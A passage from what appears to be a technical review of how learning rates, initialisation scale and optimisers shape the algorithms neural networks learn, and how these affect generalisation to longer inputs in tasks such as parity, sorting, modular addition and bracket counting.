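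At low rates, training converged. At intermediate rates, the loss levelled off noisily without converging, and at the highest rates the networks did no better than guessing. The best final accuracy came from a narrow band of initial rates just above the highest rate at which training converged. After training in this band, any low final rate led to a solution of the same quality. With higher initial rates in the intermediate range, the final accuracy was worse and depended on the final rate.

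Sadrtdinov and colleagues tested whether two solutions lay in the same low-error region by measuring the error along a straight line between their weights. If both ends have 5% error and the highest error in between is 30%, the barrier is 25 percentage points. After training in the best band, different final rates led to solutions with almost no barrier between them. After training at a low rate, sharply increasing it could move the weights out of their minimum and across a barrier into a better one, as in the catapult example.

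For these classifiers, the initial learning rate influenced which region training ended in, and an intermediate rate worked best. Based on the measured distances and barriers, the researchers conjecture that rates in the best range make the weights bounce between the walls of a wide bowl with good solutions at the bottom.

### Why a flat minimum may not help with longer inputs

The two-weight network also shows that a flatter minimum does not always improve generalisation. The higher learning rate leads to a flatter minimum, but uv ends up equal to 1 at both rates. Both networks therefore compute the same function, returning every input unchanged, whether it is the training input of 1 or an input of 1,000.

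In the counting method for parity, a weight that affects only the lookup entry for 6 has no effect on the training loss if no training string has six 1s. The loss is flat in that direction whether the entry is right or wrong, so stability cannot favour the right value at any learning rate. Stability could help only indirectly, if flat solutions happened to use the same operation at every length. There is no general reason to expect this, and a method that reuses a few weights at every step could even be sharper, because a small change to those weights would affect every answer.

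Sharpness is also open to question as a measure, because rescaling the weights into and out of a unit can change it without changing any output. The same rescaling changes the stiffness that Fort and colleagues measured. Showing that the learning rate improves length generalisation through flatness would require a measure that this rescaling does not affect, and evidence that the measure predicts accuracy on long inputs.

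### Which patterns a network learns first

A network trained with a low learning rate often does better at first, but one that starts with a high rate overtakes it soon after the rate comes down. Li, Wei and Ma (2019), in *Towards Explaining the Regularization Effect of Initial Large Learning Rate*, proposed that the order of learning explains this. They constructed a data set and proved that a two-layer network trained on it generalises better with a high initial rate.

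Their examples contained one or both of two patterns. The first is easy to fit because a linear rule separates the classes, but it is noisy, so a network needs many examples to learn the rule accurately. The second has only three basic values, z − ζ, z and z + ζ, which lie close together on a line. The appendix to their proof gives the middle value the opposite label from the other two. This pattern is easy to generalise because it has so few values, but it is hard to fit. A linear function's value at z is the average of its values at the other two points, so it cannot be positive at z and negative at both others. The network therefore needs units that switch on or off between the three points.

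At a low learning rate, the network can place these switching points precisely, so it learns the clustered pattern early. Examples that contain both patterns then have a low loss and contribute little to learning the noisy one. Suppose 200 of 1,000 examples contain only the noisy pattern, 200 contain only the clustered one, and 600 contain both. Once the network has learned the clustered pattern, only the 200 examples without it still provide a strong signal about the noisy one.

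At a high learning rate, random variation in the updates keeps moving the switching points, so the network cannot fit the clustered pattern. It therefore learns the noisy pattern from all 800 examples that contain it. When the rate is lowered, the network can also learn the clustered pattern from a few examples.

Li, Wei and Ma also tested the idea on photographs, by giving some of them a small patch that revealed the class. Networks with a low initial learning rate immediately learned to use the patch, and were less accurate on unmodified photographs. Networks with a high initial rate did not use the patch until the rate came down.

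The proof applies to a specially designed data set and uses Gaussian noise in place of the randomness of real batches. Its test examples come from the training distribution, where both patterns are valid. The low-rate network is less accurate on one of the patterns, but it has not learned a rule that breaks down on new kinds of input.

Something similar could happen in the successor task, where most carries are short. A network trained at a small learning rate might first learn a method that works only for short carries. Short carries would then have a low loss, and only the rare long ones would still push the network towards a general procedure. Researchers could test this conjecture by measuring accuracy at each recursion depth throughout training at both rates.

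*How Learning Rates Shape Neural Network Focus* (Lobacheva, Jordan and colleagues, 2024) reports related evidence from ordinary training. The paper ranks examples by their loss and concludes that networks trained at different learning rates focus their capacity on different parts of the data. This held across several architectures and data sets. It supports the idea that the learning rate affects which examples a network fits well, but does not show that the networks learn different algorithms.

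### Steps that change a network's features

A network's features are the quantities that its internal units compute from the input. If the starting weights are large and the steps small, a network can fit its training data while its features barely change from their random initialisation. Researchers call this lazy training. In feature learning, by contrast, training changes the features substantially.

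*SGD with Large Step Sizes Learns Sparse Features* (Andriushchenko, Varre and colleagues, 2022) compared small and large steps in a small network with a large initialisation scale, trained to imitate a "teacher" network with only a few units. With small steps, the units stayed close to their starting directions. With large steps, they gathered around the teacher's directions, so the network relied on a small set of distinct features. When every update used the full data set, large steps did not lead to similar sparsity or better test results, which suggests that the noise from random batches is part of the cause. A small initialisation scale can have the same effect without large steps, but training is then much slower.

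However, sparsity increases with the learning rate only up to a point. Sadrtdinov and colleagues found that networks relied on the fewest and most relevant features at about the same initial rates that gave the best final accuracy. At higher rates, the networks gradually lost the ability to extract useful features.

### Effective learning rate and late generalisation

How much an update changes the features depends on the size of the weights as well as on the learning rate. In many networks with normalisation layers, multiplying the weights by a constant leaves the output unchanged. Doubling the weights then halves the gradient. The step is half as long and the weights are twice as large, so the relative change falls to a quarter. Adam's steps have about the same length whatever the size of the gradient, so under Adam the relative change falls only to a half. This gives

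effective rate = learning rate / (size of the weights)² for gradient descent

effective rate = learning rate / (size of the weights) for Adam,

where the size is the square root of the sum of the squared weights.

*What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (Lyle, Sokar and colleagues, 2025) estimates how much a single update changes a layer's features if the gradient points in a random direction. An update one-tenth the size of the weights turns the feature vector for a given input by about 6° and switches off about 3% of the active units, while an update as large as the weights turns it by 45° and switches off 25%. Real gradients are not random, so these numbers are only a guide.

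Researchers tested how the learning rate affects grokking, in which a network fits its training data early but generalises only much later. They trained small transformers to add modulo 117 on 20% of the 13,689 possible pairs of numbers. Almost all the networks fitted these pairs within about 1,000 updates, and training continued for up to a million.

Lyle and colleagues varied the learning rate and weight decay, and in some runs periodically rescaled the weights to their original size. The networks with rescaled weights generalised quickly and consistently across seeds, while the others needed strong weight decay to do so. Weight decay can partly replace a higher learning rate because it shrinks the weights, which raises the effective learning rate.

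In another experiment, they trained networks at a learning rate too low for grokking and raised it partway through. Raising it to 0.01 led to good accuracy on unseen pairs even after several hundred thousand updates, but raising it to 0.001 did not. At 0.01, many more units changed which inputs they responded to. This is good evidence that, in modular addition, a higher rate can cause a network to switch from memorising to generalising.

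When Lyle and colleagues added normalisation layers and kept the size of the weights fixed, the networks failed to generalise even at high learning rates. The inputs to the attention heads had become too large, so each head attended to very few positions and was hard to train. Applying weight decay to the scale parameters of the normalisation layers solved the problem.

The modular addition results are not direct evidence about longer inputs, because every test sum has two numbers from the same range as in training. Lyle and colleagues measured how much the features changed, but did not identify which algorithm the networks used before and after. It is still a conjecture that feature change leads to an algorithm that works on longer inputs.

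### Higher rates and misleading patterns

In *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility*, Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues (2025) studied networks that can learn either a reliable pattern or a spurious correlation, which holds in the training data but not in the test data. In one of their tasks, each input has a long and a short string of bits, and the correct answer is the parity of the long string. The short string has the same parity in 90% of training examples but only half of test examples, so a network that relies entirely on the short string scores about 50% on the test data.

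In another task, the network identifies handwritten digits whose colour usually matches the digit in training. A third task places a digit next to a photograph, and the correct answer depends only on the photograph. The table gives the lowest and highest test accuracy across the learning rates tried. ResNet-18 and ResNet-50 are image classifiers with 18 and 50 layers.

| Task and network | Lowest accuracy | Highest accuracy |
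|---|---|---|
| Parity, fully connected network | 55.3% | 85.7% |
| Coloured digits, fully connected network | 72.7% | 76.1% |
| Coloured digits, ResNet-18 | 68.3% | 91.5% |
| Coloured digits, ResNet-50 | 55.7% | 86.4% |
| Digit and photograph, fully connected network | 35.2% | 35.4% |
| Digit and photograph, ResNet-18 | 26.2% | 47.5% |

Accuracy generally rose with the learning rate. Nearly all of these networks were trained to 100% accuracy on the training data, so the differences don't show up there. The parity result is the most relevant here because a higher rate made networks rely more on the difficult parity and less on the easy one. The effect was very small for some fully connected networks, although their learning rates covered only a tenfold range in the digit-and-photograph task.

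Barsbey and colleagues attribute the effect to confident mistakes. Suppose a network follows the misleading pattern and gets nine out of ten training examples right. Let m be the gap between the scores it gives to the two possible answers. The loss is ln(1 + e⁻ᵐ) for each right answer and ln(1 + eᵐ) for the wrong one. The wrong answer accounts for about 32% of the total loss if m is 1, and about 99% if m is 5. Large learning rates make the scores grow quickly, so the few examples that contradict the misleading pattern soon dominate the updates and push the network away from it.

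They proved that the losses on contradicting examples come to dominate as the scores grow. They also found that test accuracy correlated strongly with the largest share of the loss that these examples reached during training. The full explanation, that a high learning rate leads to large scores and these lead to a better rule, is well supported but not proved. Sparse features are probably a by-product here and not the cause of the better accuracy, because some learning rates were high enough to improve accuracy but not to make the features sparser.

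In a test on ordinary photographs, starting with a learning rate of 0.1 and lowering it to 0.001 after about 1,000 updates gave nearly the full benefit of a high rate. A high rate early in training may be enough, at least for that task.

There are two reasons for caution about the direction of the effect. Barsbey and colleagues left out learning rates at which any seed diverged or lost more than 25% in test accuracy, which removes much of the range where higher rates do harm. Changing other settings had similar effects. For coloured digits with ResNet-18, the best accuracy was 92.2% when they varied the learning rate, 91.2% when they varied momentum (how much each update depends on earlier ones) and 90.3% when they varied batch size.

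The explanation also depends on training examples that contradict the misleading pattern. No training example contradicts a lookup table for parity, because the table fails only on counts outside the training data. The successor data do contain a few such examples, the long carries. But the difference between the learning rates was clearest when Zhang and colleagues removed them, so confident mistakes on long carries cannot explain that result.

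### Tasks where high rates prevent generalisation

*Towards Understanding Grokking* (Liu, Kitouni and colleagues, 2022) maps four outcomes of training across different settings, including the learning rate. In comprehension, a network fits the training data and generalises soon afterwards. In grokking, it generalises after a delay. In memorisation, it fits the training data but never generalises, and in confusion it does not fit the training data. Networks formed useful internal representations only in a limited range of settings, which lay between memorisation and confusion and included both comprehension and grokking.

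Which solution a network learns may depend on which of two parts learns faster. To generalise, the network has to organise the vectors for the numbers, for example in order or on a circle. Meanwhile, the later layers can memorise the answers for whatever vectors they receive. If these layers learn much faster, the loss may be near zero before the vectors are organised, and further training then does little to improve them. In that case, a higher rate for the later layers favours the solution that does not generalise. The relative speed of the two parts would then matter more than the overall learning rate.

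*Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Transformers* (Minegishi, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar limit in a task about relationships between objects. By default, the task has two groups of ten objects, and each object has a partner in the other group. If object A has a certain relation to object B, A's partner has the same relation to B's partner. The network learns most of the partners from examples and has to infer the rest from the relations, which is a simple form of analogy. It also has to combine two known relations, such as "mother of" and "father of", to find which object they lead to.

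At the default learning rate of 0.0001, small transformers first fitted the training data, then learned to combine relations, and finally learned the analogies. The vectors for partnered objects moved closer together, and the vector for "partner of" became roughly the difference between an object's vector and its partner's. The network could then find an object's partner by adding the "partner of" vector to the object's vector. When the learning rate was too high, the networks did not reliably learn the analogies, and even combining relations became difficult.

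This contradicts the idea that higher rates always favour solutions that generalise, but it is weaker evidence that the rate selects between algorithms. Minegishi and colleagues compared accuracy across rates and did not report which procedure the high-rate networks used instead. Those networks may have been too unstable to learn the task. The test is also coarse, because each run holds out only one of the ten pairs of partners and the results average only three seeds.

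In other parts of the study, networks with more layers did badly on the analogies at the default learning rate but well at some other rates. Testing only the default would have made depth look like a disadvantage. In one setting with fewer relations, a network learned the analogies and then lost them as training continued, so comparing two rates at a single point in training could favour either one, depending on when the comparison was made.

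### The choice of optimiser

The learning rate is one part of the update rule. In *Optimizers Qualitatively Alter Solutions And We Should Leverage This*, Pascanu, Lyle and colleagues (2025) argue that the choice of optimiser affects what kind of solution a network learns, and that researchers should design optimisers with this in mind instead of judging them mainly by speed. Depending on how it is trained, a network may be unable to learn a function that its architecture can compute, as with parity.

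Their main evidence compares Adam and plain gradient descent with Shampoo, an optimiser that also accounts for how changing one weight affects the gradients of others. They trained small networks on three versions of a digit-recognition task, one after another, each with the pixels scrambled in a different order. They tuned each optimiser separately and started them all from the same weights. After the third version, networks trained with Shampoo had the best average accuracy across all three. Their internal vectors also varied in fewer directions, which may explain why learning a new version interfered less with the old ones.

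In a second test, the networks learned pairs of digits one after another. With Adam, they could recognise only the last pair well. Lowering Adam's learning rate did not solve this problem, but switching to Shampoo, which uses a different form of update, preserved some accuracy on earlier pairs.

Pascanu and colleagues also describe an optimiser that favours sparse networks by multiplying each weight's gradient by a power of the weight's size. With a power of one, a weight of 0.01 moves a hundredth as far as a weight of 1 for the same gradient. Small weights therefore tend to stay small, and researchers can remove many of them after training with little effect on accuracy. Training may be slower, but it produces the kind of network that the researchers chose in advance.

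They accept in principle that researchers could produce the same effects by changing how the network represents its weights, but argue that changing the optimiser may be easier, especially when fine-tuning a model whose architecture is already fixed. They also respond to the objection that networks should discover useful properties from data, without hand-designed biases, by arguing that every existing optimiser already has biases, so it is better to understand and use them.

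The general argument is convincing, and the Shampoo experiments show differences in internal vectors as well as in accuracy. But Pascanu and colleagues describe their examples as closer to thought experiments than to a new method. They say a possible goal for such optimisers is to learn a general algorithm for addition instead of a shortcut that works over a limited range, but they did not test this.

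### Is a higher rate better for generalisation?

This evidence does not support a general rule about the direction of the effect. Higher rates helped with modular addition and with misleading patterns, and the recursion head appeared at high rates in natural order. But higher rates prevented generalisation in the analogy task, and the successor networks with reverse order did about equally well at both rates.

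These results could still be consistent if performance is best at an intermediate learning rate, as Sadrtdinov and colleagues found for image classifiers. Raising the rate would then help in a study that starts from a very low rate and hurt in one that starts near the best rate. Specific rates are hard to compare between studies. Lyle and colleagues found that 0.001 was too low to cause grokking, while Minegishi and colleagues got good results at 0.0001, but their networks differed in architecture, weight size and task.

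At most, the evidence supports the rule that a higher learning rate is more likely to help if a network can fit its training data without changing its features much, or by relying on a pattern that some training examples contradict. This applies only until training becomes unstable or the features stop improving. Anil and colleagues preferred the largest stable rate on parity, which fits this rule, though batch size complicated their comparison. Even when the rule holds, the best rate for new inputs of the training length may not be the best for longer ones.

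For the successor task, a useful experiment would test higher learning rates, up to the point where training fails. If the recursion head is strongest at the same intermediate rate at which accuracy on long numbers peaks, feature change would be a plausible explanation. If accuracy peaks at a rate where the head is weak, the head is probably not what makes the network generalise.

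## Why solutions that agree at the training length differ on longer inputs

If the learning rate helps select which solution a network learns, it affects accuracy on longer inputs only when the possible solutions behave differently on those inputs. They might, for example, if the cases that one solution gets wrong are very rare at the training length but common in longer inputs. A network that learned that solution would then become less accurate as inputs get longer, while a network that handles those cases would stay accurate.

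Izzo, Nichani and Lee (2025) prove in *Quantitative Bounds for Length Generalization in Transformers* that a transformer of the kind they study generalises to longer inputs when its behaviour on the shorter training inputs can "simulate" its internal behaviour on the longer ones. In sorting, short inputs rarely contain the difficult cases that are common in long ones.

### How longer lists change the sorting task

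A network that sorts the list 40, 7, 52, 41 should write 7, 40, 41, 52. After the first number, it has to find the smallest number larger than the one it just wrote at each step. The gap is the difference between these two numbers, which is 33 after 7 and only 1 after 40.

Suppose a list contains K different numbers, chosen at random from 1 to N. They divide the range from 0 to N + 1 into K + 1 stretches with the same average length, so

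mean gap = (N + 1) / (K + 1).

For N = 256, the mean gap is 257/17, or about 15, in a list of 16 numbers, and 257/129, or about 2, in a list of 128. The share of gaps equal to 1 is K/N. A list also contains, on average,

K(K−1)(K−2)(K−3) / (N(N−1)(N−2))

blocks of four consecutive numbers, such as 40, 41, 42, 43.

| List length K | Mean gap | Share of gaps equal to 1 | Blocks of four consecutive numbers per list |
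|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 15.1 | 6% | 0.003 |
| 32 | 7.8 | 13% | 0.05 |
| 64 | 4.0 | 25% | 0.9 |
| 128 | 2.0 | 50% | 15 |
| 256 | 1 | 100% | 253 |

A list of length 16 has about one gap of 1 on average, but clusters of close numbers are rare. Only about one list in 380 contains four consecutive numbers, so a network could fail on all of these lists and still sort more than 99% of its training lists correctly. At length 128, a list contains 15 such blocks on average, so the same network would sort almost every list incorrectly.

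The table also suggests why a few long training inputs can be more useful than many short ones, as in the bounds of Henry and colleagues. Blocks of four are about 20 times as common in a list of 32 numbers as in a list of 16.

### Two solutions that sort 16 numbers perfectly

In *Transformers Learn Two Competing Sorting Algorithms, and Only One Length-Generalizes*, Gatmiry, Henry and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers on lists of 16 numbers and tested them on lists of every length up to N. The networks had two layers, each with one attention head, and no position codes. Training ran for 60,000 updates, each on 4,096 new lists, for a total of about 246 million lists. The networks reached 100% accuracy early, and training continued until the loss was close to zero. The runs used the same data in the same order and differed only in their starting weights.

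Gatmiry and colleagues then removed the second attention layer from each trained network. Accuracy on whole lists almost always either stayed at 100% or fell to about 0%. They call a network single-stage if it did not need this layer and two-stage if it did. Every network needed its first attention layer.

All these networks were perfect at the training length. On longer lists, the two-stage networks remained almost perfectly accurate, even on the longest possible list, which contains every number from 1 to N, but the single-stage networks became less accurate as the lists grew. The researchers measured accuracy as the share of individual numbers that were right, so the decline was not just because longer lists have more places for a mistake.

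In a single-stage network, the attention head reads mostly from the correct next number but also from several larger ones. Sometimes it reads most strongly from a wrong number, and the network still gives the right answer. Gatmiry and colleagues therefore suggest that attention picks out a set of candidates and the feed-forward layers choose among them. This choice is probably easier when the candidates are 15 apart than when they are consecutive, such as 41, 42 and 43.

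Tests at the training length also confirmed the weakness. Single-stage networks could not sort a shuffled list of consecutive numbers, while two-stage networks could. Almost certainly, neither type had seen such a list in training, because 16 numbers chosen at random from 256 are all consecutive only about twice in 10²³ attempts.

### How two-stage networks divide the work

Most two-stage networks could handle small gaps with the first attention layer alone but needed the second for larger ones. Removing the second layer reduced accuracy on whole lists to about zero, but most of these networks still always found the next number when the gap was 1. A minority did not, so the division of work between the layers varied across seeds.

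Gatmiry and colleagues tested this division causally by forcing attention towards a wrong number and recording how often the network then wrote that number. They tested 23 two-stage networks trained on lists of 32 numbers between 1 and 512. When they redirected the first layer, they changed only the part of its output that bypasses the second layer. At a gap of 1, redirecting either layer could change the answer, but how often it did so varied widely between seeds. At a gap of 20, redirecting the first layer had almost no effect, whereas redirecting the second changed the answer nearly every time.

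At medium gaps, the layers seem to work together. The first layer attended most strongly to the correct next number about 86% of the time, and the second about 99.5%. The researchers propose that the first layer gives the second an upper limit. For example, if the network has just written 250 and the first layer attends to 270, the second layer only has to rank the numbers between 250 and 270 correctly, rather than the whole vocabulary.

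They tested this by choosing which number the first layer attended to after 250. The second layer's attention usually peaked between 250 and the chosen number, and the peak moved up as they chose larger numbers, but only to about 300. The pattern also did not hold when the chosen number was very close to 250, which fits the finding that the first layer mostly handles small gaps without help.

The hint may keep the search manageable in long lists. If we count as candidates the numbers that received more than 4% of the first layer's attention, two-stage networks had about 1.5 candidates at the training length and 3.1 at eight times that length. Single-stage networks went from 3.6 to 8.7.

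The two-stage and single-stage networks use different algorithms by the working definition from the permutation and modular addition cases. In the two-stage network, the first layer passes a limit to the second, and changing that limit moves the second layer's attention in a predictable direction. A single-stage network gives the same answers without any contribution from the second attention layer, so a description of the two-stage procedure would make wrong predictions about it. The evidence for the limit is less complete than the evidence for the ablation result, because most of the detailed tests forced the first layer to attend to a single number, which it does not normally do. When the researchers divided its attention equally among two to four numbers, the second layer behaved much the same and followed the smallest of them.

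### The effect of the training length

If small gaps cause the failures, changing the training length should affect them, and it did. Gatmiry and colleagues kept N at 256 and trained 50 networks at each of several lengths between 4 and 64. Single-stage networks trained on lists of 32 got 89% of the individual numbers right in a completely consecutive list. If the errors were independent, such a network would get all 31 steps right only about 3% of the time. Single-stage networks trained on lists of 64 got every number right in this test.

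Two-stage networks trained on 16 or more numbers generalised almost perfectly to lists of 256. Those trained on shorter lists varied in accuracy and none was perfect, even though they used both layers. Among networks trained on only four numbers, accuracy at length 256 correlated (0.77) with how closely the first layer attended to the input at a gap of 1. A two-stage structure therefore helps only if training includes enough small gaps for the first layer to specialise in them.

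Training on long lists created the opposite weakness, which was difficulty with large gaps between numbers. Each network handled gaps up to a certain size and failed abruptly above it, and this limit fell as the training lists got longer. A network trained only on lists of 64, with a mean gap of 4, may therefore have trouble with a short list whose numbers are far apart.

### Steering the networks with the starting weights

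The starting weights determined which solution a network learned, and Gatmiry and colleagues found that they could control the outcome by varying the initialisation scale of each layer. They trained networks from 100 seeds in each of several conditions, with N = 128.

| Scale of first layer | Scale of second layer | Two-stage networks |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 26% |
| 0.01 | 0.013 | 100% |
| 0.012 | 0.01 | 0% |

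With 100 seeds per condition, chance cannot explain these differences. If the true share of two-stage networks were still 26%, the probability of getting none in 100 runs would be less than one in a trillion. The steered networks mostly generalised as expected for their type. However, when the second layer's starting weights were much larger than the first's, a few two-stage networks relied too heavily on the second layer and did worse on long lists.

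The researchers suggest that the layer with larger starting weights gets larger gradients and so develops useful structure first. If the first layer learns to sort before the second contributes, using the second would reduce the loss little further. This explanation is plausible but incomplete, because they trained with AdamW, which largely cancels differences in gradient size. Larger weights also make a layer's output larger, which could also lead that layer to learn first.

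Networks were also more likely to be two-stage when the task was harder. Almost all were single-stage with a vocabulary of 64 numbers, and most were two-stage with 512. Wider networks were less likely to be two-stage. All of them were with vectors of length 32, and none were with vectors of length 80. The second layer seems to become useful when one layer has trouble telling neighbouring numbers apart.

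All the main experiments in this study used a learning rate of 0.03, so they support the claim that the learned algorithm affects behaviour on longer inputs, but not that the learning rate affects which algorithm is learned. There is some reason to expect that it would. At the full rate of 0.03, one AdamW update can move a weight by about three times its typical starting size of 0.01, and changing that starting size by 0.002 or 0.003 was enough to switch the outcome. Yang and colleagues also remark, citing earlier experiments, that length generalisation is often sensitive to initialisation and learning rate. But nobody has reported how the share of two-stage sorting networks changes with the learning rate, although the experiment would be fairly easy to run.

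### A task on which the simpler solution does better

Networks that use fewer layers can generalise better. Gatmiry and colleagues trained the same kind of network to find the smallest number in a list. The lists again had 16 numbers, this time from 1 to 4,096 with repetition allowed. The networks that did not need the second attention layer did better on longer lists than those that did.

The two types had different weaknesses. Two-stage networks did badly when many numbers were close to the minimum. Single-stage networks handled these lists better but had more trouble with duplicates. The researchers offer a possible explanation for the duplicates. Suppose the minimum has attention score a₁, and each of n copies of the next number has score a₂. The minimum gets more attention than all the copies together only if

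a₁ − a₂ > ln n.

For two copies the difference must exceed 0.7, and for ten copies 2.3.

Longer lists contain many more of the cases that two-stage networks get wrong, in which other numbers lie close to the minimum. On average, about 0.4 other numbers lie within 100 of the minimum in a list of 16, and about 6 do in a list of 256. Single-stage networks have trouble with extra copies of the second-smallest number, but these remain uncommon, at about 0.06 per list even at length 256.

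In a third task, the network receives eight coin values and a target, and must repeatedly subtract the largest coin that fits. With coins of 1, 5 and 12 and a target of 30, for example, it should write the remainders 18, 6, 1 and 0. As in sorting, networks that relied more on the second layer tended to do better with larger sets of coins, but the correlation was weaker and many networks fell between the two types.

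Longer random inputs contain more of the difficult cases in sorting and in parity solved with a lookup table, but not in the successor task. There, a random binary number needs about two rule applications on average, whether it has 17 digits or 40. Long carries were common in Zhang and colleagues' tests only because of how they chose the test numbers.

### A second attention head removes the failure

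The sorting failure disappeared when Gatmiry and colleagues gave each layer two heads. In one set of two-layer networks with two heads per layer, every network was single-stage and generalised to longer lists. Single-layer networks also generalised to longer lists with two heads, but not with one.

The number of layers in use therefore does not determine length generalisation. Single-stage networks failed because one head could not separate close numbers reliably enough, and a second head solved this without a second layer. Removing either head made the network fail, so both contributed. Each head may handle different gaps between numbers, as the two layers do, but the researchers did not establish this.

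The earlier pattern returned in networks with four layers and one head in each. Those that could work with only their first attention layer failed on long lists, while those that needed two, three or four layers succeeded. But the clear division of work by gap size did not appear in the deeper networks, and the researchers did not work out how these networks sort.

### Attention that spreads out

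Longer inputs can also weaken attention itself, because each head has to divide the same total among more positions. Suppose the correct item has a score 5 higher than every other item, and the others are equal. Among n items, its share of the attention is

e⁵ / (e⁵ + n − 1),

which is 91% for 16 items, 37% for 256 and 3.5% for 4,096. The scores haven't changed, but the head now mostly returns an average of irrelevant items.

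In *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)* (2024), Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues proved that this dispersion eventually affects every ordinary attention head that reads from the whole input, if there are finitely many possible input tokens. The scores then have a fixed maximum and minimum, so the gap between the top score and the rest can't keep growing as the input gets longer. They trained a network with one head to find the largest item in sets of up to 16. Its accuracy was 98.6% at 16 items, 89.7% at 128, 53.8% at 1,024 and 12.4% at 16,384. Sharpening the attention when it became too diffuse raised accuracy at 1,024 items only to 57.7%.

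The success of the two-stage sorting networks is consistent with dispersion. Their lists could not be longer than the vocabulary, which limited the test length, and the hint from the first layer kept the number of candidates small. Different solutions can fail at different lengths. A larger lead in the scores delays failure but requires larger weights. The learning rate and weight decay both influence the size of the weights, so they could affect the input length up to which attention stays sharp, though Veličković and colleagues did not test this.

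### Small errors that accumulate

A network can also fail on long inputs that contain no new kind of case, because it repeats a slightly inaccurate operation too many times. For example, in *Exploring the Long-Term Generalization of Counting Behavior in RNNs*, El-Naggar, Madhyastha and Weyde (2022) trained three types of recurrent network to recognise when every opening bracket in a string has a matching closing one. A network can do this by adding 1 to a counter for each opening bracket and subtracting 1 for each closing one.

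Suppose a network subtracts 1.002 instead of 1 from its counter for each closing bracket, and treats any value below 0.5 as zero. After 25 opening brackets, it correctly reports a complete string at the 25th closing bracket. After 500 opening brackets, the counter falls to 0.002 at the 499th closing bracket, so the network reports a complete string one bracket too early.

The training strings had up to 50 brackets. Two of the three network types, LSTMs and GRUs, had 100% accuracy at these lengths. Both failed on every string of 1,000 brackets, but the LSTMs made their first mistake after about 917 brackets on average and the GRUs after about 473. In theory, an LSTM can count exactly, unlike a GRU, but the trained LSTMs didn't, and longer training improved them only slowly. In a test with 500 opening brackets followed by 500 closing ones, most LSTMs failed just before the end, as they would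 if they subtracted slightly too much from their count.

The same problem affects recent looped transformers, which apply the same layers repeatedly so that longer problems can get more computation. *Beyond the Training Horizon* (Liang, Jin and Pan, 2026) studied two designs on tasks that included following a chain of relations from one object to another. One design kept the current object at a fixed position in the network, and the other passed it from position to position. Both kept working somewhat beyond the training length of 12 tokens, but became unreliable at greater lengths.

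For the design with a fixed position, the researchers gave the network an input of 30 tokens and measured its accuracy on steps 12 to 19. On average, it reached the right object in only 5.5% of these steps. They then replaced its internal record of the current object with the record from a run on just the first 20 tokens, and accuracy rose to 83.6%. The replacement left the relations in the long input unchanged, so most of the failure came from deterioration of the record.

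A network can contain the right information without that information affecting its answer. In the other design, a simple readout could still identify an object from its record after several further passes through the layers, but the network could no longer use the record to find the next object. Liang and colleagues found a direction in the internal vectors that distinguished usable records from unusable ones. Adding this direction to an old record let the network take the next step again.

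If hₖ is the probability of a first error at step k, the probability of completing K steps without error is

(1 − h₁)(1 − h₂) … (1 − h_K).

If the chance of an error is h at every step, the chance of completing K steps without one is (1 − h)ᴷ. A network that averages one error in 10,000 steps and another that averages one in 1,000 would complete 10 steps without an error 99.9% and 99.0% of the time, but 1,000 steps only 90.5% and 36.8% of the time. Liang and colleagues found that their networks rarely recovered from an error and that errors became more likely at later steps, so accuracy can fall faster than (1 − h)ᴷ.

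Networks can differ on longer inputs even if they learned the same algorithm. If low learning rates made the successor networks less precise, as Zhang and colleagues' 2024 wording suggests, each further X0 in a long carry would be another chance for error. A tiny difference at the training length could then become large on longer numbers.

### Learning a finite set of states

Some networks avoid both problems. The running-bit method for parity, for example, needs only two states, "even" and "odd", at any input length. In *Algorithm Development in Neural Networks* (2025), van Rossem and Saxe studied how a recurrent network learns such a method. They trained it on all 2,046 strings of up to 10 bits, and it then solved strings of up to 10,000 bits.

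They recorded the network's internal vector after each string and treated nearly identical vectors as one state. By adding another bit and seeing which state came next, they could draw the network as an automaton at each stage of training.

Training had two phases. In the first, the number of states grew until the strings formed a tree, with separate states for different strings, so the network had in effect memorised an answer for each one. The second phase began at about the time the training loss reached zero. States merged until every further bit led to an existing state. The automaton was then finite, and accuracy rose suddenly at all lengths. The final automaton still had more than two states, but combining the equivalent ones left exactly two, "even" and "odd".

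The merging happens because similar internal vectors produce similar outputs. The strings 11 and 0110 both have an even number of 1s, so their correct answers are the same whatever bits come next. If the network's output is right for 11 and wrong for 0110, moving the vector for 0110 towards the vector for 11 brings its output closer to the right answer. Training can therefore pull the two vectors together even though nothing in the loss rewards having fewer states.

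Van Rossem and Saxe derived a condition for this from a simplified model of two nearby vectors. Let d² be their squared distance at the start, p² the average squared difference between the network's predictions from them, and M the number of continuations in the training data. Let r be the effective learning rate of the vectors divided by that of the map from vectors to outputs. For two strings that always require the same future answers, the final squared distance is

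d² − M × r × p²/d²,

or zero if this is negative. Take d² = 0.04, p² = 0.0004 and r = 1. With three continuations the result is 0.01, so the vectors stay apart. With five it is negative, and they merge.

Two states can merge only if they agree on every continuation in the training data, as all 103,460 pairs that merged in the experiment did. The strings must also be long enough, because with small starting weights each further bit brings the vectors closer together. Finally, the network needs enough data and small enough starting weights. Networks that did not meet these last two requirements still fitted all their training strings but were no better than guessing on strings of 100 bits, and the boundary between failure and perfect accuracy was sharp.

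A finite set of states probably also protects a network from accumulating errors. If the network maps all vectors near the one for "even" to almost the same place at the next step, a small deviation disappears. A bracket counter can't remove deviations as easily, because it needs a different value for every possible number of open brackets.

The account works less well for transformers, which do not apply one fixed operation to a single state at every token. In a small transformer trained on modular subtraction, van Rossem and Saxe found no clear merging of the internal vectors, although the attention patterns first grew in number and then merged. They did not test whether this merging helps with longer inputs.

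The merging condition depends on the ratio of two rates, so multiplying both by the same number leaves it unchanged. In this model, a higher overall learning rate makes states merge sooner but does not change which ones merge. The model assumes infinitely small steps and no noise, so it excludes the effects of large steps on stability and features. If the overall learning rate influences whether a network learns a finite automaton, it would have to do so through those effects. When van Rossem and Saxe mapped the boundary, they varied the amount of data and the starting weights, not the learning rate.

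## Predicting behaviour on unseen inputs from the mechanism

In the sorting experiments, removing one layer showed which networks would fail on long lists. The reconstructed successor algorithm explained why numbers made up only of 1s accounted for 91% of the failures. A stricter test is to inspect many networks on ordinary inputs only, then predict how each will handle a new kind of input. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (Li, Kaufmann et al., 2025) reports such a test on several hundred small transformers.

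### Two rules that agree in training

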